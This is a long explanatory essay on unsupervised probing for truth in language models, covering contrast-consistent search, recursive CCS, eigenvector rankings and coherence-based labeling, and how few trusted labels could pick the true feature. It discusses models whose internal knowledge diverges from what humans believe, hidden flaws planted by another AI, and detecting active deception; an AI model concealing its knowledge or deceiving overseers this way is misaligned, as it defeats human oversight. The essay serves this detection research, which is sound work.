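# Choosing the truth feature from a few unsupervised candidates with scarce trusted labels

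## The proposal: a few candidates, then a few deciding bits

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a yes-or-no property from those activations, such as whether a review is favorable or whether a statement is true. Researchers normally train a probe on examples that people have labeled. Unsupervised probing for truth instead searches the activations, without labels, for a feature that satisfies the same constraints as truth, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Several features may satisfy these constraints. In December 2022 Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that the approach could still work because the search would leave only a handful of candidates, and a few more bits of information would identify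 the right one.

Suppose such a search on some future model has returned two probes. Both output "yes" for "Are cats mammals?" and "no" for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", and they agree on thousands of other questions whose answers people can check. Then somebody gives the model a program of several million lines, written by another AI system, and asks whether it contains a deliberately hidden flaw. One probe outputs "yes" and the other "no", and no reviewer can determine which is right.

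A likely explanation is that one probe has found the truth feature, which tracks what the model itself represents as true, while the other has found a human-belief feature, which tracks what the model predicts an informed person would believe. The two features coincide on ordinary questions, so the probes' long record of agreement doesn't show which is which. Choosing between the two probes takes only one bit of information, but it must be about a question on which they disagree.

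Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the worry behind this case before the probes existed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model would then hold information about the tampering that the footage does not reveal, and the open problem is how to extract it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that holds even in the worst case, while Burns was content with one that works on the models people train in practice.

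### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

The proposal starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the same month. CCS begins by writing each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". One half of this contrast pair is true and the other is false, and nobody needs to know which.

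Burns and colleagues then run both halves through the model and keep the activations at the last word-piece of each. These activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters, so they remove the first by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for the "No" activations. A linear probe then multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output stands for the probability that the text is true, with p⁺ denoting the output on the "Yes" half and p⁻ the output on the "No" half.

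What remains is to choose the weights. CCS picks those that make the following loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Alone, it can be minimized by a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence term, penalizes that probe because the term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would minimize the confidence term, but the consistency term rules it out.

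The table shows five probes that the fitting might have produced, applied to the pair for "Are cats mammals?" The last column gives the probability of "Yes" that CCS would report, which is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Reported "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
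| Accepts both halves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Rejects both halves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The first probe, reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The three middle probes score badly, as intended. The reversed probe, which labels "cats are mammals" false, scores slightly better than the probe that labels it true.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer or the other, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. They also tried to mislead the models with a preamble of absurd answers, but only UnifiedQA reacted much. Its accuracy under direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1%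 to 83.8%, so the probe was not simply copying the output. The preamble may not have made UnifiedQA imitate falsehoods, though, since a preamble of correct answers had much the same effect.

The averages combine very uneven results. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on Llama-2-7b and got 99% accuracy on statements about which country a city is in, 87% on film reviews and 54%, close to guessing, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They also fitted probes with one term of the loss at a time. With only the confidence term, accuracy on the city statements was still 98%. With only the consistency term, it dropped to 70% and did not recover when they blocked the undecided solution by other means. Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that truth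 is often one of those directions in a well-made set of contrast pairs.

This counts against the original explanation, in which logical consistency singles out truth. If Schouten and Bloem are right, CCS finds a feature largely because the feature is prominent, and requiring it to obey the negation rule excludes fewer features than one might expect.

### The bit that the loss leaves out

The last row of the table illustrates a general property of the loss. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant in a linear probe changes each output p to 1 − p, so two probabilities that add up to one still do. If they add up to exactly one, the confidence term does not change either, so a probe with outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with outputs 0.1 and 0.9. If they do not, the original loss can be slightly lower for one of the two probes, as it was in the table, but which one has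 nothing to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem remove this difference by using a confidence term that takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

CCS sorts statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Even a single perfect probe needs one more bit of information before anyone can use it.

Burns and colleagues took that bit from the test set's labels. They computed accuracy under both orientations and reported the better of the two, which they describe as a simplification for evaluation. This is defensible, but it means that no probe oriented this way can score below 50%, whereas a prompt or a supervised probe can. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still orient their unsupervised probes in whichever direction scores best against the correct answers.

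In principle, one trusted label is enough to set the orientation bit. A trusted label is an answer whose correctness somebody has established without relying on the model under study, and the question can be as easy as the one about cats. In practice a user would want several labels, though easy ones are plentiful, because a probe that is right 71% of the time will sometimes get even an easy question wrong, and a single label on that question would orient the probe the wrong way.

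Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify the false group without labels, though they did not use it in their evaluations. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statement is the false group. This method requires the model to be able to evaluate such compound statements. It works because falsehood obeys the same negation rule as truth but breaks the rule for "and".

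Neither device helps with the case of the hidden flaw. Both probes there get the cats right, so an easy label can orient them but can't eliminate either one. The rule for "and" doesn't separate them because what an informed person believes also obeys it, at least roughly. Choosing among correctly oriented probes therefore requires additional bits.

### Burns's case for a short list

Burns made the wider argument for unsupervised methods in an essay that accompanied the paper. If developers train a model to write what people rate as true, then on questions too hard for the raters to judge, the model will either make only claims they can assess, which leaves some of its knowledge unused, or learn to produce false claims that they accept. An unsupervised method does not depend on the raters, so there is no built-in reason for it to fail where they do. Burns also argued that if the method treats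 easy and hard questions alike, its success on questions people can answer is some evidence about how it performs on questions they cannot.

He thought the negation rule alone would not be enough to single out what a superhuman model represents as true. A model that learns by predicting human text will still represent what people would say, and CCS might well find that instead. He proposed adding more unsupervised constraints, and laid out the proposal as four hypotheses about a future model he called GPT-n.

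The first is that such a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, meaning features that satisfy the consistency rules whether or not they track truth. His reason was that few such features are useful to the model. When it processes a claim, it may help to compute whether the claim is true and whether people would think it true, but it will rarely help to compute whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt mentions him.

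Next, Burns supposed that researchers can find all of these features. They could run the search once, then run it again for a feature that also has a low loss but does not correlate with the first, and repeat until they find no more.

The third hypothesis is that one of the features on the resulting list reports what the model itself takes to be true. Burns argued for this in two steps. First, if a prompt contains a series of very hard questions, each with its correct answer, a good enough text predictor should answer the next hard question correctly too, provided it has the knowledge. Second, keeping track of whether the text so far is true helps it do this, much as keeping track of sentiment helps it predict a review. In a later exchange, Burns put the probability that a superhuman model will represent truth in the relevant sense at roughly 75 to 80%. Most of that estimate depended on the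 qualification that if the model does not do so by default, a change of prompt or training will easily make it do so.

If these three hold, little work remains, and Burns measured it in bits. Each deciding bit halves the set of surviving candidates, so one bit is enough to choose between two candidates, three bits among eight, and ten bits among 1,024. He usually imagined one to three bits remaining at this stage, and thought that even ten would probably not make much difference and that reaching this point might be "almost the full problem".

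His last hypothesis is that even these bits need not come from people, because properties of the candidates themselves could supply them. For example, a feature that represents human beliefs should stay near 50% on questions too hard for any human. This is the most speculative part of the proposal and the easiest to drop. Someone who doubts it but accepts the other three hypotheses can still use a few trusted labels to choose from the short list. In the ideal case, ten well-chosen labels could identify the right one among a thousand candidates.

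Schouten and Bloem's later results include a small example of what Burns had in mind. On a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, CCS usually did little better than guessing. Their method returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. The top direction tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. One bit was enough to choose between these two candidates, but the better one was still right only 70% of the time, so the best candidate on a list is not necessarily a good one.

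### What Burns did not claim

The essay discusses its gaps more openly than the paper does. Burns wrote that the results do not show that future models will represent truth in a simple way on questions people cannot answer, or that anyone can separate what a model believes from what a person would say. They also do not show that CCS recovers superhuman knowledge or catches a model that is actively deceiving its users. He assumed for the argument that the model does not try to obscure its representations. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented something like "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it. If so, every accuracy figure quoted above measures how well CCS finds the human-belief feature, and no model he could test yet presented the choice that the proposal addresses.

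He also saw that a model might contain a lot of knowledge without connecting it to sentences. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts of chess and Go but no words for them. A language model could have an accurate picture of a chemical process without computing whether a given English sentence about the process is true. In that case there would be no truth feature to find, and no number of deciding bits would help.

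Experiments from the last two years bear on a milder form of this worry, that the feature exists but is not prominent enough for an unsupervised method to find. Canavan and colleagues used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the answers from nearly every method they tried, including CCS, matched political leaning better than correctness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an extreme case designed to fail. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. They then used a newer label-free method to search for a coherent set of judgments, and it did no better than guessing.

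Neither result counts directly against a list of candidates, because each concerns only the single best answer a method returns. Canavan and colleagues hoped, much as Burns did, that one of several prominent features would be the right one even if the most prominent was not. They tested this by combining many probes into a weighted vote, which helped with some of the distracting features, but not reliably. However, voting differs from choosing one probe, because a probe that tracks truth will be outvoted if most of the others track political leaning.

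### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied to the essay with some sympathy. His main objection was that Burns had focused on the wrong distinction by separating unsupervised methods from supervised ones. He argued that unsupervised methods mostly succeed when the model represents truth simply enough, and that a supervised method that favors simple probes should then succeed too. If truth is a single direction in the activations, reading it off is far simpler than almost any of the ways of cheating that the report describes, and more demanding consistency checks should rule out the other truth-like features. On this view, the core question is how simply a model represents truth, whether or not anyone uses labels to find it.

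Christiano doubted that Burns had answered that question. He accepted that a good predictor would continue a list of correct answers correctly, and even that it would represent truth in some sense. His concern was how hard that representation is to decode. Burns needed the truthful decoder to be simpler than one that uses everything the model knows to produce whatever answer minimizes the training loss. Christiano still gave the hypothesis better than even odds, at least until models are some way past human level. He also suggested that human level may be special because language models learn from text that people wrote. A model may therefore treat easy and hard questions differently even if the method treats them alike.

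Christiano was also less impressed by the results. He was not surprised that CCS does about as well as direct questioning, since one would expect a model to have a clean representation of something close to what it is about to output. He found the comparison with the supervised probe more informative, and estimated that CCS closed about half the gap to it. The paper's averages give a smaller share, 40% measured from direct questioning and about a quarter measured from the corrected version of it. Christiano noted that this comparison is also hard to interpret, because a supervised probe learns from its labels what the task is.

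He advised adding whatever labels one has, since they can only make a method more likely to work, but said that one should suspect overfitting if the method performs well only with them. He was unsure whether it is better to train on consistency and validate with labels or to train on labels and validate with consistency, and suggested exploring both. Burns did not see what the second approach would add, because he would not learn much from finding that a supervised probe was consistent in the ways people can check. Burns aimed to combine enough properties that only the truth would satisfy them all.

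Later work partly answers Christiano's question, for statements that people can check. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that the direction separating true from false affirmative sentences becomes more consistent with the direction for sentences in general as models become more capable, which is what one would hope to see if truth were becoming simpler to read. Even a few labels can help. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) derives a direction from the average displacement over fifty labeled examples, without any fitting. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, this direction ranks the correct one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

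Fifty labels for a usable, if mediocre, probe is a manageable number, which makes Burns's three bits somewhat less impressive. A short list of candidates would hardly be worth the trouble if it only saved labels on questions people can answer. The case for it rests on questions people can't answer, where even one trusted answer may be hard to get, and where no one could tell whether a probe trained on fifty easy examples had learned the truth feature or the human-belief feature.

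The number of candidates also depends on how simple the truth feature is to read. If a linear probe is enough, the search can be limited to linear probes. Otherwise it has to include more complex decoders, which can find many more features that merely behave like truth. We therefore need to measure how many candidates remain in a real model, and how many bits are available to decide between them when they differ on questions that people cannot answer.

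## Producing candidates by repeated unsupervised search

Burns expected researchers to find a model's truth-like features by running the search repeatedly and requiring a different feature each time. In the published version of CCS, Burns and colleagues fitted each probe ten times from different random weights, but they didn't require the runs to find different features, and they kept only the run with the lowest loss. To get a list of candidates, a researcher has to keep all ten runs or stop the search from returning to a direction it has already found.

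### New random starts

The simplest procedure repeats the CCS search, changing only the starting point. Each run starts from random weights scaled to length one, minimizes the CCS loss, and stores the resulting probe. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two stored probes align. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights, after each probe's weights are scaled to length one. It is 1 if the probes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Since CCS leaves the orientation open, two probes with a similarity of −1 are the same candidate, as they would be with a similarity of 1.

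Fabien Roger tried this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). He used two models from the original CCS paper, UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. For each model, he kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy, and he repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Where CCS was accurate, the ten probes for a dataset pointed in roughly the same direction.

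Roger counts a cosine similarity of 0.4 as large, and it is far beyond chance, because two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. But 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so the directions are only loosely aligned and two probes can still disagree on some inputs.

Restarts can also produce quite different features. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) fitted 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. In one experiment they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, short texts to sort by topic, with a prompt that described the general outlook of a character called Alice. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the correct topic. The full set of 50 therefore contained both candidates, but a single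 probe would have had little more than an even chance of being the right one.

When the prompt stated Alice's opinion after each film review, this split disappeared, and the probes tracked her opinion and did poorly on the review itself. Random restarts therefore sample features according to how easily the search converges to them. If a fraction q of starts leads to a feature, then n starts all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a better than 95% chance of finding the feature, five starts are enough when q is 1/2, but 59 are needed when q is 1/20. If every start leads to a more prominent feature, adding more starts does not help.

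### Recursive CCS

The alternative is to forbid the search from reusing what it has found. Nora Belrose suggested the idea, and Roger called it recursive CCS. It works as follows:

1. Fit a CCS probe and store its direction, scaled to length one.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it.
3. Fit a new CCS probe to what remains. Its direction is orthogonal to the stored one.
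4. Store the new direction, remove it as well, and repeat.

Roger ran 20 rounds. With a single probe fitted to all of UnifiedQA's datasets, accuracy was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second. Average accuracy fell only slightly over all 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA. The directions are unlikely to be quirks of individual datasets, because fitting one probe to all the datasets was only slightly less accurate than fitting one to each.

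Twenty directions is far more than the handful Burns had predicted. Roger estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of them are often good candidates too. Burns replied that the experiment did not show that the directions give different answers, which is the kind of difference he cared about.

The number of candidates depends on what each round removes. In a separate test, Roger used labels to compute the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, and removed that instead of a CCS direction. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. This single removal erased the information about truth that a linear probe could use, whereas removing a CCS direction erases very little of it.

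Burns suggested computing a similar direction without labels, from the two groups into which CCS sorts the statements. He wanted a better probe, but the idea could also make recursive CCS stricter. Removing the difference between the two groups would force the next probe to sort the statements differently, so the list would contain fewer near-duplicates. But it might also remove the candidate one wants. If the first probe has found the human-belief feature, and truth agrees with human belief on nearly every question in the dataset, removing everything related to human belief would remove most of the truth feature too. Plain recursive CCS produces more near-duplicates, but it is less likely to lose the truth feature.

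Roger also checked whether the probes obey the negation rule on questions outside the training set. On these questions, the fitted probes sometimes had a higher CCS loss than a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything, which has a loss of 0.2 (0.04 for inconsistency and 0.16 for lack of confidence). They often rated both halves of a pair true, or both false, but still gave the right answer on average because they usually gave the correct half the higher probability. A candidate can therefore be accurate without obeying the negation rule, and anyone who screens candidates by loss should use held-out pairs.

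### The random-probe baseline

The 91% accuracy in the second round seems less impressive when compared with probes that haven't been fitted at all. Roger scored probes with their random starting weights, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

A small part of the excess over 50% comes from using the test labels to choose the better orientation. On 400 test questions, the number Burns and colleagues used for most datasets, that choice would raise a coin-flipping probe's accuracy to about 52%. The rest is presumably because the activations vary so strongly with the answer that even an arbitrary direction picks up some of the variation. Burns agreed that random probes are the right comparison, but doubted that the result would hold for most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four fifths of the errors.

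Random directions do not do this well everywhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them to separate test prompts from ordinary users' conversations in six models. At every layer, they ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one about half the time. The comparison with Roger is not exact, because this experiment did not reverse the directions that scored below one half, and the scores of a direction and its reverse average one half. However, the scores also stayed close to one half from draw to draw, and they would have varied more if arbitrary directions carried much information about the feature.

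Random probes can also serve as candidates, since they take almost no computation to produce. Canavan and colleagues built their weighted votes from pools of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or principal components (the orthogonal directions along which the contrast pairs differ most). In the test with political statements, every method except the votes over principal components followed political leaning. This suggests that some of the lower-ranked components carried information about correctness that the top one did not. A random probe mixes a little of every feature, so a pool of them may contain no single probe worth choosing.

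### A ranked list from one computation

Schouten and Bloem replaced the repeated fitting with a standard problem from linear algebra. They start from the same centered activations as CCS. For any direction w of length one, let aᵢ be the projection of the "Yes" half of pair i onto w, and bᵢ that of the "No" half. A projection measures how far the activation extends along the direction. If w captures what separates the two halves, aᵢ and bᵢ should be large and opposite, so their product should be strongly negative. The score of a direction is therefore

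S(w) = −2 Σ aᵢbᵢ

This equals Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²), which is the spread of the differences minus the spread of the halves. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the first sum by the second instead of subtracting. The table shows a single pair's contribution to the difference and the ratio for that pair alone.

| Projections of "Yes" and "No" | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|
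| 3 and −3 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | −18 | 0 |

In the second row, the halves are perfectly opposed, but the direction barely varies, so the opposition may be noise. The difference version gives this row almost no credit, while the ratio version treats it like the first row. In practice, the two versions had similar accuracy, and Schouten and Bloem used the difference version for their remaining experiments.

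The best directions can be computed from two tables with one row per pair, X⁺ for the "Yes" activations and X⁻ for the "No" activations. The score is then S(w) = wᵀMw, where M = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺). An eigenvector of M is a direction w that M only rescales, so that Mw = λw, and the eigenvalue λ is that direction's score. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the highest score, and each later eigenvector has the highest score among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Recursive CCS imposes the same orthogonality constraint, but here one calculation returns every direction, without random starts.

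Where CCS was reliable, the top eigenvector matched it almost exactly, and both scored 99% on statements about cities. Where CCS's accuracy varied with its random start, the eigenvector, which doesn't depend on one, scored between the best and worst runs. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 30 CCS runs ranged from 49% to 90%, and the top eigenvector scored 82%.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, worked on a related eigenvector method in spring 2023. Its objective is a weighted sum of matrices, one for each property the researchers want: high variance, consistency under negation, the same answer to paraphrases, and agreement with any available labels. Constraints of the kind Burns wanted are therefore easy to add. But the paraphrase term helped slightly if at all, and the negation term made results worse on average across all layers.

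### Reading the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues roughly indicate how many features the data contain. On Amazon product reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that the two halves of each pair differ in one main way. On SNLI, the eigenvalues declined gradually, which suggests several features. Schouten and Bloem found such flat spectra on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results, so a flat spectrum also suggests that a single probe's result may depend on luck.

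A dominant eigenvalue does not show that the feature found is truth, or even that it is a single feature inside the model. If truth and human belief agree on every question in the dataset, the activations shift along both directions together, and the calculation tends to return one blended direction. Features can be counted separately from the spectrum only if they differ on the data supplied. Fortunately, the search needs no labels, so the data can include questions nobody can answer. Burns made this point to Roger when defending the choice to judge CCS on its training questions.

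COPA, the dataset of plausible causes and effects, shows what a second large eigenvalue can mean. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions whose two options differed most along the top direction. The table lists four of these questions.

| Situation | Option with the higher value | Option with the lower value | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests | His guests went hungry (3.2) | His guests were gracious (−2.3) | Lower |
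| I finished a page of the book | I ripped out the next page (3.1) | I turned to the next page (−3.5) | Lower |
| The smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner (3.1) | I lit a candle (−2.2) | Higher |
| A man cut in front of me in the line | I confronted him (2.3) | I smiled at him (−2.9) | Higher |

The more unpleasant option got the higher value every time, whether or not it was the sensible answer. Reversing the direction would not help, because it would then get the other two questions wrong. Both values were close to zero when neither option was clearly more pleasant, as with a burglary in which either the owners were asleep or the alarm went off. Over the whole dataset, this direction was right 53% of the time.

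The second direction was right 70% of the time. Random restarts would only occasionally have produced a comparable probe, because the median CCS run reached just 55% accuracy.

A simpler list of candidates can also include an accurate direction that isn't ranked first. Schouten and Bloem also computed ordinary principal components of the differences, using activations from the period that ends each statement. On comparisons between numbers, the first component was 56% accurate and the fourth was 94% accurate. On the cities data, the first was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. The first direction from their own method was 93% accurate on the number comparisons and 99% accurate on the cities data. An unsupervised ranking can therefore help decide which candidates to check first, but it doesn't justify discarding those ranked lower.

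### Whole labelings as candidates

A candidate need not be a direction. It can be a complete set of answers to a list of questions, with no claim about where in the model they come from. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label-free method behind the poem experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for such labelings. It gives each labeling D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

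P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label when shown all the other questions with their labels. It is high if every label is easy to guess from the rest. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both labeled true. The weight α starts at 50.

The statements "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code", together with their converses, can be labeled true or false in 16 ways. Requiring each statement and its converse to get opposite labels leaves four. Two of those are coherent, one favoring honesty and correct code and the other favoring lying and cheating. P(D) is higher for the first because the model has learned what "harmless" means. The wording of the task therefore helps set the orientation, which CCS leaves open.

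Large datasets have too many possible labelings to check them all. ICM starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores helps the search avoid getting stuck on a labeling that scores better than similar ones but isn't the best overall.

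Restarts of this search mostly led to labelings of similar quality. On a test of common misconceptions, eight random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as eight correct ones, with slightly more variation. Eight wrong ones lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search revisits and corrects its early labels. This consistency helps when one answer is needed, but it makes restarts a poor source of alternatives. Labelings with equal accuracy can still differ, however. Two that are each 90% right can disagree on up to 20% of the questions, so one should compare them question by question.

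The search is also less stable than these results suggest. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reran the published code in early 2026 with the original settings. On a dataset of chatbot replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. Without trusted labels, nobody would have known when to stop. Saving the labeling at intervals would at least keep the more accurate version among the candidates.

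Shrivastava and colleagues found a procedure that uses less computation and did about as well on these datasets. It asks the model for answers, puts some of them into the prompt as examples, and asks again. One could start it from many different sets of examples, but this may not add much variety, since starting with random labels instead of the model's own first answers made little difference to the result. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason. It treats ICM, this kind of bootstrapping, and debate between models as related ways of maximizing the joint likelihood of all the answers. If so, running all three would produce fewer independent candidates than it appears to.

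When a task has no obvious right answer, unsupervised search can label examples by an unintended feature. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a reader who had replicated the method reported applying it to everyday moral dilemmas. According to the model's generated explanation, the labels separated restrained choices from assertive ones. That distinction is coherent, but it does not obviously match the one between right and wrong.

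### Choices that change the list

Every procedure above fixes some settings, such as the token position where activations are read, and changing them can add candidates or reorder the list. Researchers usually read the last token because, in models such as GPT-J, only that position has access to the whole text. Roger found that adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, but not a supervised probe. Reading the activations eight layers earlier restored some of the accuracy. UnifiedQA did not have this problem. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next token.

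The best layer also differs between models. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. How well CCS separated the two kinds of statement depended on both the layer and the architecture. Cosine similarity cannot compare probes from different layers because their weights apply to different activations, but we can still compare their answers.

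Farquhar and colleagues objected that the wording of the prompt changes which feature CCS finds, and that there is no principled reason to prefer one wording. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single probe, but it is partly useful for building a list of candidates, because CCS may find a feature with a new wording that it missed with the old one.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that supervised truth probes trained on different tasks are nearly orthogonal, and that no combination of probes from other tasks matches a probe trained on the task itself. This is compatible with Roger's single probe for many datasets, because that probe was fitted on all of them. But a list of candidates built from easy questions may lack the direction that works on hard ones. The mix of correct and incorrect answers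 also matters. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did much worse on a set of arithmetic problems whose solutions were all correct than on a balanced set. A search for malicious code would have a similar imbalance, because most of the available examples are likely to be harmless.

Regularization, a penalty on large weights, affects how much noise ends up among the candidates. Roger removed the small penalty that CCS normally uses, and the loss on test questions became much worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a similar problem in supervised probes fitted by least squares. Without a penalty, their weights concentrate on directions in which the activations hardly vary, and changing the activations along those directions does not change the model's output as it should. A penalty reduces this concentration but does not guarantee that the probe finds a direction the model uses.

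Each combination of these settings needs its own search. GPT-J has 28 layers, and Burns and colleagues used about nine prompts per dataset, so two token positions already give 504 searches, each of which can return 20 or more directions. The number of candidates therefore depends on how widely one searches as well as on how many features the model has.

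## Counting the candidates that really differ

Roger found twenty orthogonal directions with recursive CCS, and varying the layer, prompt and token position could add thousands more. If many of these directions give the same answers, there are fewer candidates to choose between than those totals suggest. Burns wanted to know how many candidates are functionally different, meaning they give different answers to at least some questions of interest.

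### Orthogonal directions with identical answers

In the discussion below Roger's post, Alex Mennen described a simple case in which the two ways of counting give different results. Suppose that an activation consists of 20 numbers, each equal to X plus its own noise, where X is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe that reads only the first number and outputs "true" when it is positive is practically always right, because the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to change the sign. The same is true of a probe that reads only one of the other numbers. These 20 probes are orthogonal, but they are effectively the same classifier because they agree on practically every statement.

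This case reproduces both of Roger's main results. If recursive CCS removes the first number, 19 equally good ones remain, so accuracy hardly falls. The average true activation and the average false one differ by 2 in every position. Removing the direction of this difference subtracts the mean of the 20 numbers from each of them, which cancels X and leaves only noise, so accuracy drops to 50%.

Burns guessed that something similar explains the real data. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space, many different planes will fit between them. He would treat a 20-dimensional space of probes as one candidate if they all split the statements roughly the same way.

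Picking one direction out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The minimum of 20 bits in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* also covers combinations of directions, with one yes-or-no choice for each direction, which gives about a million combinations. But in Mennen's case every combination is a positive multiple of X plus noise, so the million probes amount to one classifier, and choosing among them requires no labels. Roger's 20 bits measure the length of a direction's description, which matters to someone who wants to edit the model's activations but not to someone who only wants its answers.

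We can't tell from Roger's accuracy figures how similar his probes were. The first two were 92% and 91% accurate, so they could have disagreed on as few as 1% of the questions, which would make them near-duplicates, or as many as 17%, which would leave room for a real difference. If their errors were independent, they disagreed on about 16%.

### Why the removal experiment doesn't give a count

The drop to 50% can occur even when there are two truth-like features, though Burns took it as a sign that there is functionally only one. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The first represents whether a statement is true and the second whether people believe it, and they match for 90% of statements. The average activations for true and false statements then differ by 2 in the first number and 1.6 in the second. Removing the direction of this difference leaves a single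 quantity, proportional to the second number minus 0.8 times the first.

| True? | Believed? | Share of statements | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 0.2 |
| No | No | 45% | −0.2 |
| Yes | No | 5% | −1.8 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 1.8 |

The last column averages zero for both true and false statements. When the two averages are equal, logistic regression, the usual way to fit a supervised probe, fits best by ignoring its input, so its accuracy falls to 50%. But the sign of what remains is exactly the human-belief feature, which matches the truth for 90% of the statements.

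CCS might still find that feature here because it doesn't depend on the averages, but noise much larger than 0.2 would hide most of it. CCS failed along with the supervised probes in Roger's experiment, which is only mild evidence against a second prominent feature in those datasets.

### Counting by agreement

A more useful count compares the candidates' answers directly:

1. Orient each candidate with a few easy labels, and drop any that get many easy questions wrong.
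2. Run the remaining candidates on a large set of hard questions. These need no labels.
3. For each pair of candidates, calculate the share of questions on which they give the same answer.
4. Group the candidates so that every pair within a group agrees above a chosen threshold.
5. Count the groups.

The table shows invented agreement rates for six probes.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
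| A | – | 97% | 95% | 68% | 66% | 88% |
| B | | – | 96% | 69% | 67% | 89% |
| C | | | – | 67% | 65% | 87% |
| D | | | | – | 94% | 60% |
| E | | | | | – | 58% |

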